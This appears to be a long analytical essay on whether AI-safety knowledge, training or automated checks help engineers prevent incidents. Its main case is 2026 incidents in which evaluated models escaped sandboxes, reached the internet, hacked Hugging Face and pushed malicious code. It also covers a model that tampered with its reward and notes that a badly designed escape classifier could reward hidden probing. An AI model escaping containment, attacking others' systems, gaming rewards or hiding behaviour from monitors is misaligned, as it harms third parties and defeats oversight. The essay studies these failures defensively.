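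OpenAI had several chances to notice before the models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw a model using the message board, and models reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the people who led the response in July |
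| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the models caused Artifactory to fail | The security team opened an incident, closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service; evaluations then resumed |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials | Staff investigated and began stopping runs |

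Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, but OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to help cancel some credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

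The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that one team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the open internet. The people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how this happened, and concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

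The decision on 27 June is the clearest case in which someone could have stopped a run and chose not to. It is easy to judge the staff on call unfairly, because large computer systems constantly produce odd alerts, and an engineer who stopped an evaluation for each one would waste computing power and get very little done. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff had rightly dismissed. AISI's team had a much easier decision, because it quickly found that a model had proposed malicious code to a real public project.

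Still, models that should have been isolated were exchanging messages, so their isolation had already partly failed. An engineer who saw this only as an unusual use of a package store might reasonably have put off investigating it. If she also knew that a capable model may work around its restrictions to complete a task, she would have had a reason to check what else the models could reach before letting them continue.

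The same knowledge might have changed the response on 5 July. Closing the weakness and removing the exposed credentials are sensible steps against a human intruder, who then has to find another way in. But OpenAI was about to restart the evaluations, which would again give the models a reason to look for a way out. By 8 July the models had internet access and a message board again, and the intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days.

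Another sign was that none of OpenAI's models had ever correctly answered 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that models discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. AISI found a related fault in its own test, where some misconfigured instructions made it look to the model as if the task could not be solved within the intended limits. AISI adds that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because a model sometimes acted the same way when it had everything it needed. But a task that no model has ever solved can lead a persistent model to look for a solution outside those limits, and whoever maintains the test can find such tasks without understanding much about AI safety.

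### What outsiders have been able to check

Most of what is known about these decisions comes from the organisations that made them. OpenAI invited in two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, who worked there for a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That leaves out the observation in May, the alert on 27 June and the response on 5 July, for which OpenAI's own account is the main source. The account is unflattering enough to OpenAI to be fairly credible, but it doesn't explain what the staff on call knew.

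On 9 September, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate all four of its incidents. Anthropic promised METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November.

METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic's work, which are easy to confuse with this one. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed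 up its own development?* confirms that the November report is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

AISI also said it intended to work with METR on an independent review. AISI and Anthropic have both reported further findings on AISI's incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. If they recognised the test, engineers can't assume they would hold back after reaching a real system.

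### Did anyone lack the knowledge?

These organisations seem to have known enough about AI safety. AISI exists to find dangerous behaviour in AI models, and its published guidelines on sandboxes recommend fitting the sandbox to the evaluation. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* reports experiments in which AI agents turned to offensive hacking on their own. Anthropic had moved staff into security work from April, but says this effort missed evaluations, especially third-party ones.

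Even specialists were surprised by what the models did. AISI says it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity, and one of the outside investigators at OpenAI wrote a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. An introductory course could have taught an engineer that models sometimes act outside their task, but probably not that models in mid-2026 would do so for days at a time against strangers' computers.

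These cases don't show that knowing about AI safety is useless to an individual engineer, because nobody has reported what the people who set up the networks or answered the alerts understood about AI risk. An organisation can employ many experts and still leave a network setting to someone who has never spoken to them. The cases are also a biased sample, because an engineer who tested a connection and closed it before anything went wrong would not appear in an incident report. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, which may reflect better precautions, different tests or luck.

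The benefit would probably have varied between the three organisations. At Anthropic, ordinary security habits and clear responsibility for the network could have been enough if the engineer had access to Irregular's machines. AISI's staff surely knew the basics already, but they needed a reminder to reconsider an old decision given what new models could do.

The OpenAI case is the strongest evidence that engineers need to know the basics of AI safety. The monitoring tool worked, and responders traced the alert to its source. The on-call staff apparently had the authority to stop the evaluation, so understanding what they had found could have directly changed the outcome.

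## Does learning about a risk change what engineers do?

If the OpenAI staff on call in June had known more about how capable models behave, they might have stopped the evaluation. But the knowledge would have helped only if they had remembered it during their shift and acted on it. An employer could test whether engineers do this by teaching the safety basics to a random half of them, then later giving all of them the same routine task with a hazard in it, such as a grader whose input includes the model's chain of thought. If more of the taught engineers than the untaught ones removed the chain of thought, the lesson would have changed what they do.

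Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether learning about a risk changes what AI engineers do. Such an experiment would be hard to run because AI companies keep their training code secret and have little engineering time to spare, and because engineers who knew they were in an experiment would look harder for hazards than usual. *Think First, Verify Always* (2025), a randomised trial, gave 76 of 151 American adults a three-minute lesson on threats to computer users, such as phishing messages written by AI. These threats have little to do with building AI. The nearest study of AI experts measured their beliefs about risk but not their actions.

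Evidence about behaviour therefore has to come from other fields, and the most useful comes from studies of programmers storing passwords and students buying lunch. A lesson can teach people a fact without changing their opinion, change their opinion without changing what they do, or change what they do without preventing any harm. Opinions are much easier to measure than behaviour, so most studies don't measure behaviour.

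### What AI experts know and what they believe

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms.

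One of the safety terms in Field's survey was instrumental convergence, the idea about shared intermediate goals. Rogers-Smith gave it as an example of what would-be contributors at DeepMind should be able to explain. In the survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of the term. Some of them may have known the idea without the name, since 51% of the sample agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

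People who knew the safety terms better tended to take the risks more seriously. One of the terms was scalable oversight, which means keeping control of AI systems that are more capable than the people overseeing them. Only 15% of those familiar with it agreed that "we can always just turn off" AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

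Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a fairly weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. The two answers share about 5% of their variation, which is the square of the correlation.

Even a strong correlation would not show that knowledge changes judgement. People may read about AI risk because they already worry about it. A person's job may also explain both their knowledge and their worry. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and presumably many had applied because they were worried. The safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A small group that differs this much from the rest in both knowledge and concern can produce a correlation across the whole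 sample, even if learning the terms changed nobody's mind. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and those already interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply.

The survey provides little evidence about engineers in particular, because only about 18 of the 111 respondents worked in industry and some of those were researchers. The industry group was more inclined than the other two to think the risks overstated, but less inclined to agree that safety work wastes time. An engineer with those views might be willing to fix an unsafe grader.

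Field also ran a small experiment that randomly assigned each participant a text to read, so neither earlier worry nor choice of job could explain the result. There were four texts: a summary of fears about alignment by Stuart Russell, author of a leading AI textbook; an older warning about technology by Bill Joy; a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and Aschenbrenner's account had much the same effect as the WIRED article.

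This study is the closest anyone has come to testing whether safety knowledge changes experts' judgement, and it found no clear effect. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if random assignment split them evenly. The reading took less than five minutes, while an introductory course takes many hours. The result is therefore decent evidence that one short article won't transform an expert's views, but weak evidence about the effect of a course.

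Researchers' opinions have shifted over longer periods. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of the machine learning researchers surveyed said the field should give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar 2016 survey. Part of the rise may come from different definitions of safety, since the later survey's definition was broad enough to include making systems more robust. Agreeing that the field should do more also doesn't commit researchers to changing their own work.

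### What developers say they would do

Asking people how they would act in a particular case comes closer to measuring behaviour. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) presented 11 dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The ACM, a professional association for computing, offers its code as a basis for ethical decisions. Many of the dilemmas came from questions programmers had posted online, about matters such as collecting users' data or being honest with a customer.

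Participants imagined starting as lead developer at a fictional company. About half learned that the ACM code of ethics was central to the company's culture, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the 11 cases, for students or for professionals.

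For AI engineers, this result is more relevant to company values and mission statements than to courses. Both groups had just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only the added effect of a written code. Most people also accept the principles in such a code before they read it. The basics of AI safety, however, include claims an engineer may never have heard, such as that a model might fail a test on purpose. New information might change decisions even if familiar principles do not. Studies of codes in other professions have had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code in front of them.

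A side finding is more encouraging. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software. Judging by the published totals, 12 of the other 44 students had been willing, as had 42 of the 105 professionals, only one of whom mentioned Volkswagen.

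McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if someone helped them see how their work resembles notorious cases. AI engineers now have such cases, and one who remembers how OpenAI's models reached the internet through a package store may check more carefully which connections her own sandbox permits. But the study did not randomly assign students to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow the news may be more careful anyway. Students who recognised the story could also tell which answer would look bad. Seeing the problem was not enough to stop it at Volkswagen, where engineers objected to their managers about the software but did not go to the authorities.

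All these answers describe intentions, which may not predict the code programmers write. In an experiment with freelance programmers, 30 said they store passwords securely even if the client doesn't ask for it, but 14 of them had just delivered a first version that didn't store passwords securely.

### Knowing about a risk and thinking of it at work

That experiment is one of a series on how programmers store passwords. If a website stores passwords as users typed them, anyone who steals the database can read them all. A careful programmer instead stores a hash, a scrambled form that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. She adds random text, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it, so that two users with the same password get different hashes.

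Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn a working day to write the registration page for a social network (*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, 2017). The researchers told half of the students to store the passwords securely, and told the other half that the study was about how easy certain programming tools are to use. Every student in the second group stored the passwords in plain text.

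Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues then extended the study to 40 students. Of the 20 who were not given the instruction, two tried to protect the passwords and both gave up. Many students who had failed to protect the passwords said they would have taken more care for a real company.

*If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) tested this excuse. The researchers posed as a start-up with a website for sharing sports photos, said their developer had just left, and hired 43 freelancers on ordinary contracts for 100 or 200 euros. One freelancer suspected that the job was a study, so they left him out of the main comparison. The table shows how many people protected the passwords at all. For the freelancers, it counts only the first version.

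| | With an instruction to store passwords securely | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

The freelancers believed that real people would use the site, yet most of those who weren't given the instruction left it unprotected. The researchers found no effect of higher pay or more experience, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one.

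Many of the freelancers could have done better, as a follow-up request showed. Fourteen of those without the instruction had submitted code that stored passwords in plain text. When the supposed employer asked them to store the passwords securely, ten used hashing. One took four minutes to add a method that scored 6 out of 7 for security, the highest score anyone achieved. Another called the job "a piece of cake" but added a badly outdated method.

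So a person can know about a risk, or be able to look up the remedy in minutes, and still not think of the risk while working on something else. The students and freelancers were concentrating on making the page work. A programmer who forgets to hash a password gets no error message, and neither does an AI engineer whose grader can see the chain of thought.

Some freelancers may have thought of the risk and decided it wasn't their job. Several said that a client who wants security should ask for it in the task description, and one wanted another 20 euros to add it. The experiment can't separate forgetting from declining responsibility, and both probably played a part. The difference matters for AI companies because an engineer who forgets needs a reminder, while one who thinks somebody else is checking the network needs to be told that checking it is her job.

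An instruction was not enough on its own either, partly because some freelancers who tried to follow it knew too little about the methods. Of the eight who failed despite having the instruction, three ignored it and delivered plain text. The other five chose methods that didn't work. Three used Base64, a way of rewriting data that anyone can reverse, and two used encryption, which a thief who finds the key can undo. Even among the 13 who succeeded, five used MD5, an outdated method, with no salt.

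#### Whether knowledge made any difference

In the 2017 study, some students with a good understanding of security failed to apply it, and some with very little wrote secure code. Every secure student solution in the two laboratory studies relied on copied code. Naiakshina and colleagues also cite an experiment by Acar and colleagues with GitHub users, in which a background in security was not associated with safer code.

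Knowledge can still matter. All these studies compare people who happened to know different amounts, and an instruction reminds people rather than teaching them, so none of the studies tests the effect of teaching. The instruction also worked only for people who had the knowledge or could find it. Whoever wrote the good code that the students copied presumably understood security. Engineers may not yet have anything reliable to copy for a hazard that AI companies have only just discovered.

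People may benefit more from a warning about a particular danger while they are creating it than from a general prompt to think first. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), researchers prompted some developers to write a specification before coding. Those developers stored passwords only slightly more securely than the rest. Just 38% of the developers remembered to use a hash and 14% to add a salt, though some recognised the threats once they had time to reflect. By contrast, in an experiment by Gorski and colleagues with 53 GitHub users, 73% of the participants who received a warning and advice from the programming tool went on to improve their insecure code. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

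#### How far this carries over to AI engineering

There are reasons to expect AI engineers to do better than the freelancers. Freelancers may never hear about their code again after handing it over, whereas engineers at an AI company work with the same colleagues for years, and other engineers often read their code before anyone uses it. Some AI companies also deliberately hire people who care about AI risk.

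Passwords are an easy test in one respect, though, because the danger is well known and the word "password" is itself a reminder of it. An engineer who builds a training environment sees a field called something like "transcript", which doesn't suggest any danger. If programmers can overlook a risk that most of their profession knows about, AI engineers can surely overlook one that they learned about once in a course.

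The staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June were answering an alert, so they didn't have to think of the hazard unprompted. The password studies suggest that knowledge helps most when something has already drawn a person's attention to the problem. The studies don't show whether the OpenAI staff had that knowledge.

### When a lesson changed behaviour

None of the password experiments included any teaching. A test of whether teaching changes behavior needs a lesson, a comparison group and a record of what people did afterwards, and few studies have all three. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two sets of data on donations to student charities. Together they suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect, but he thought the evidence too limited to support much of a conclusion.

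Research on teaching ethics to scientists, whose work is closer to engineering, rarely measures behaviour. A 2017 meta-analysis by Watts and colleagues did not try to assess it. Almost all the studies it combined had measured moral reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of professional standards. Good results on these measures show that students learned something, but not whether they later worked differently.

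*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) avoided this problem by using food receipts. Singer, who is famous for arguing against eating meat, and Cokelet expected a class on the subject to change what students bought, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect. Philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but they report eating it about as often.

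The study began with 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at a Californian university. About half read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional video. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. The researchers obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students from the weeks before and after the class.

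Schwitzgebel was wrong. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In the meat group, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity group. In a further test with free restaurant vouchers, only 10% of each group used them for a vegetarian meal.

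About 1,000 students answered the opinion questions, compared with 87 experts who got past the reading in Field's survey. A shift of the same size could easily have gone unnoticed in Field's smaller sample.

The charity lesson had much less effect. It made students no more critical of spending money on luxuries, and they were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some may have reacted against the challenge, or realised how much they would have to give up. An engineer who learns that her well-paid job might be harmful could react the same way.

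#### The film, the teacher and the other students

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment and tried to find out which part of the class had worked. This time all the students read and discussed the article, and about half of the discussion groups first watched the video, with its graphic footage from factory farms. The researchers compared the students' purchases with those of students who weren't taking the courses.

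Opinions changed about as much with the film as without it. The share of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 35% to 51% in the film groups, and from 37% to 56% in the others. Purchases seemed to differ more: meat fell from 30% to 21% of purchases among students who had seen the film, but only from 30% to 25% among those who hadn't, which was barely statistically significant. The researchers had receipts for just 113 of these students, so the film's apparent advantage may be due to chance. If it is real, two groups with very similar opinions behaved differently, perhaps because students choosing lunch remember a disturbing image more readily than an argument.

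Students also seem to have been influenced by the people around them. At the end of each class, they could pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student had stood up and said they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest. Pledges were also more common in groups whose assistant had revealed being vegetarian than in those whose assistant had revealed eating meat. Engineers are probably influenced by their colleagues too, so an engineer's response to a doubtful alert may depend as much on whether her colleagues stop evaluations as on what she learned in a course.

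The effect of a single lesson may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues with 215 students in economics classes. Half of the classes spent about 55 minutes on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of those students' purchases, then slowly returned to about its old level by the end of the academic year. The pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and colleagues from collecting longer records of their own. An AI engineer may take a safety course years before facing the decision it was meant to prepare her for.

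#### Harm, and the kinds of decision a lesson can reach

None of these experiments measured harm. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite a projection that 256 million fewer land animals would be reared and die each year if everyone in the United States ate 3% less meat, but they didn't observe that effect. No thief attacked the freelancers' website. Even the best of this research therefore can't show that a lesson prevents injuries or, in the case of AI, reduces the number of models that reach strangers' computers.

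The meat studies are the best evidence that a short lesson can change what people do. Lunch has some unusual advantages as a test, because people choose it every day, the choice is easy to change, and it is obviously what the class was about. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that people are more likely to use what they learned in a classroom when its connection to their situation is easy to see and recall.

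On that reasoning, a course on AI safety should be more likely to influence decisions such as whether to take a job in pre-training or publish a way to make training cheaper. An engineer who has taken the course will probably recognise these as the kind of decisions it discussed. But she could lose a salary or a promotion by acting on what she learned, which is a much bigger sacrifice than giving up a chicken sandwich. The direction of any effect is also harder to predict. Philosophers who write about factory farming mostly agree that it is better to eat less factory-farmed meat, while AI experts disagree about capabilities work. A course might persuade one engineer to leave a company and another to join it, and a study that measured only the average would show no effect.

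Engineers would mostly agree on how to fix an unsafe network setting or a grader with access to too much information once somebody pointed out the problem. In these cases the difficulty is noticing it, as it was for the programmers who stored passwords. A course could help by telling engineers what to look for, but they would have to remember it during routine work, with nothing on the screen to remind them.

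## Can checks and rules stand in for what each engineer knows?

An engineer who has to remember a hazard during routine work will sometimes forget it, however good her course was. An AI company can rely less on her memory by making the safe option the default, having programs search for known mistakes, and requiring a second person to review risky changes. The password experiments support this approach, because a tool that hashed every password automatically would have protected users even when the programmer forgot. One check can also cover every engineer who could make the mistake, whereas teaching has to reach each of them, including new hires.

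### How the safeguards work

A firewall, which controls traffic into and out of a network, can block every outgoing connection except those to addresses on an approved list. If a program in a sandbox tries to contact a website that isn't on the list, the firewall drops the connection. An engineer who needs a new address has to ask for it to be added.

Closing a network by default makes it easier to notice when someone forgets a step. An engineer who forgets to close an open network gets a working sandbox and no sign of trouble, while one who forgets to open a closed network gets an error message and loses an hour. The list of permitted addresses can still be wrong. OpenAI's models reached the internet through a package service they had permission to use, so someone has to check where each permitted address leads.

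To scan for forbidden grader inputs, the training system can save a model's chain of thought and, separately, everything the grader receives while the model attempts a task. A program then flags any passage from the chain of thought that also appears in the grader's input. Because the scan examines the actual input, it can catch a mistake even if the engineer was sure she had left the reasoning out. A company can run it on a few trial attempts before training and keep it running once training starts.

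Reviewing a training environment takes longer, because a person usually makes the final decision. For the login task, a reviewer might read several attempts that earned the full reward and send the environment back if the model had copied the answer from a later version of the code. If the review is compulsory, the training system rejects any environment without a recorded approval, so an engineer in a hurry can't skip the review.

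### What Anthropic changed in 2026

An automated system at Anthropic already reviewed every environment before and during training, but by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. People had to judge each environment the system flagged, and faults appeared faster than they could deal with them. Anthropic had also traced its accidental exposures of chains of thought to several misconfigurations in code that had grown messy.

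In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying code so that every environment and reward has to follow an agreed specification, and added technical measures to keep chains of thought out of training. During the freeze, the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process, and each repaired environment had to pass the new review before entering another training run.

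During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration. Faulty environments had got into production even though Anthropic's staff presumably knew more about reward hacking than most engineers do and an automated review covered everything. This weakens the case for relying on either engineers' knowledge or automated checks. Anthropic gives no later figure, so outsiders can't tell how much better the new process is.

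Anthropic's best evidence that repairing environments is worth the effort is an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad in the same cybersecurity simulations. But all 80 environments allowed cheating, whereas the faults in the production mix were more varied and affected a much smaller share of it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much harm the freeze prevented.

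#### New terms for outside testers

After discovering in July that its models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

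- Keep the sandbox closed to the internet by default, with a connection only to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision before the real tests begin.
- Confirm that each challenge has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the network.
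- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and stop any run that goes beyond its limits.

The advice on phrasing is a rule that can save an engineer from having to foresee a problem. If she tells a model that it has no internet access and she is wrong, the model may treat the real websites it finds as part of the exercise. If she instead tells it to stay off the internet, the instruction still applies even if the network turns out to be open.

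Some of the practices still require judgement. A tester who wants internet access has to work out with Anthropic whether they could reliably detect and halt a run in which the model exceeded its limits. They can't determine this from a list of settings when nobody has tested the model before.

#### The 150 engineers

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Press coverage made this move look like a response to the July incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* didn't say when it began, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* dated it to the end of August.

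Anthropic says the move was part of a company-wide security effort that began in early April, more than three months before it discovered the incidents. It doesn't say when the first transfers happened. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer, so the transfer was probably mostly over when the incidents became public. Anthropic's reasons were that its newest model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, its own use of AI agents had outgrown its monitoring, and it was adding infrastructure quickly.

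The effort produced some useful changes. For example, Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and fewer accounts have permanent access to the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But Anthropic has not given any measured result, such as a fall in the number of successful test attacks, or explained what the teams' criteria were. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, suggests a lot of work remains. In May, the company delayed research on more extreme security measures to concentrate on a long list of ordinary improvements, and it aims to complete a strong majority of those by July 2027.

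The transfer is a good example of rules standing in for knowledge. A product engineer can remove unnecessary accounts without having an opinion on how AI might cause a catastrophe, because someone else has decided that the accounts are dangerous and when the work is finished. The transfer also shows the weakness of this arrangement, because blocking traffic on Anthropic's own clusters did not close the network that Irregular had built.

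### What other rules require people to know

Industries with dangerous machinery have long used automatic safeguards, and they also regulate what the people who build those safeguards must know. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and software systems on which people's safety depends, such as the emergency shutdown on an offshore gas platform. In a draft of the first edition, IEC (1997) told organisations to have procedures to ensure that people are competent in the activities they are accountable for. The second edition made competence a binding requirement for everyone who carries out a defined activity, according to Process Engineering's *A fresh approach to functional safety*.

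The standard links competence to a person's particular duties. *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety* (Generowicz, 2013) explains that an employer must consider the person's responsibilities and the level of supervision required. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* give the example of someone installing a pressure transmitter, who has to be able to do that job properly but doesn't have to be an expert in functional safety.

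The possible consequences of a mistake also matter. Britain's Health and Safety Executive and two professional bodies wrote *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007) to help organisations meet requirements like these. It advises employers to put in effort in proportion to the risk that incompetence would create. If more could go wrong, an employer may need to define the necessary skills more rigorously, assess people more often and supervise them more closely.

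HSE also wants people to know the hazards and failures of the equipment they are responsible for. Its example is a programmer who is competent to write software for a car's engine but may not know how a computer-controlled suspension can fail. HSE would not consider her fully competent to write suspension software until she knows this. A security engineer who comes from a bank and doesn't yet know that the intruder may be the model itself is in much the same position.

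Under HSE's approach, her new employer would therefore have to make sure she learned at least that part of the safety basics. It wouldn't have to teach her why researchers disagree about the future of AI. It could still hire her first, since HSE allows someone with minor gaps to start work with precautions such as extra supervision. This fits how METR and Apollo Research recruit, provided they teach her the missing part before letting her work alone.

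Competence rules also have limits. Generowicz points out that the main functional safety certificates are evidence of training and knowledge, and that an exam can't establish whether someone writes robust software or leads a team well. He reports that at least 90% of 35 major industrial incidents between 1987 and 2012 resulted from multiple systematic failures, such as errors in specification, design or operation, not just random equipment faults. He thinks the underlying problems tend to lie with management, while most of the training goes to engineers. None of this shows whether IEC 61508's competence rules have reduced accidents.

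#### The AI literacy duty

The European Union's AI Act has a much looser rule, Article 4, which has applied since February 2025 to organisations that provide AI systems or use them in their work. According to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), the original text required these organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf. The European Commission's guidance on that version, *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions would often not be enough.

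The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, softened the duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The lawmakers were concerned about the burden on smaller companies. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted to abolish the organisations' duty, but Parliament insisted on keeping it in this weaker form.

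A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new version an "obligation of means", which requires effort but not a particular result. The original was already close to that, since it required only an organisation's best efforts.

Article 4 gives little guidance on what an engineer who builds training environments should know. It requires organisations to take account of people's technical knowledge and the context in which they will use a system. But it is less specific than HSE, which expects people to know how their own equipment can fail. An AI company could probably comply by running a general course that never mentioned graders.

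### Where checks still depend on knowledge

Somebody has to understand a danger well enough to design a check for it, and a badly designed check can make things worse. When Anthropic adapted its escape classifier for reinforcement learning, it had to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the new monitoring. Suppose the classifier ended every attempt in which it detected the model probing the sandbox, and those attempts received no reward. A model that probed without triggering the classifier could still finish the task and receive the full reward, so training would favour better-hidden probing. A skilled programmer who hadn't thought about how models respond to rewards could easily build such a classifier.

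Somebody also has to know where a check stops working. Anthropic tried examining a representative sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the document that describes how its models should behave. The examination found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped doing it routinely. Stopping was a reasonable use of staff time if the existing reviews are thorough, but two reviews can also agree because they miss the same faults. Only someone who can think of faults that both would miss could tell which is the case.

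Finally, a flag is useful only if the person who receives it takes it seriously. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer than necessary. This is an easy mistake to make when false alarms are common. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 environments, 100 of them faulty, a scan that flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones raises 90 correct flags and 90 false ones. A reviewer who dismisses one in five of the correct flags lets through 18 faulty environments, while the scan misses only 10, so in this example a better reviewer could help more than a better scan.

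Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, which will help reviewers who are in a hurry more than those who don't understand what they are looking at. The *Competency framework for independent safety assessors* from the IET, a British engineering body, calls for people who assess the safety of other people's systems to know the technology as well as the principles of safety, and to be able to stay independent. Environment reviewers need that independence too, because a colleague is usually waiting to start a training run.

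AI systems may take over some of this work. Anthropic built one that looks for ways around its biological weapons classifiers, and compared it with outsiders who are offered rewards for finding such weaknesses. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks to months. Anthropic reported these results itself, and its staff had already decided which classifiers to attack and what counted as success. But the results suggest that once people have identified a danger, they may not need to search for every instance of it themselves.

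### A grader that the scan does not cover

Suppose a company has the scan described earlier, which compares each grader's input with the model's chain of thought. An engineer is building a grader for long software repairs. Some attempts run to hundreds of pages, so she has a second model summarise each one and gives the grader only the summary. She sends the summariser the whole record, including the chain of thought.

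The scan finds nothing because the summary words the reasoning differently, but the reasoning can still affect the reward. The model might consider cheating, decide against it and repair the website honestly. If the summary mentions that the model considered cheating, the grader may still give a lower score, and training can then teach the model to hide such thoughts.

| Step | Who acts | What that person needs to know |
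|---|---|---|
| Design the scan | A safety researcher or an engineer | Why the reasoning must not affect the reward, and by which routes it could |
| Build the grader | The engineer | That other people rely on the chain of thought, and what the summariser reads |
| Run the scan | Nobody | Nothing, but the result is falsely reassuring |
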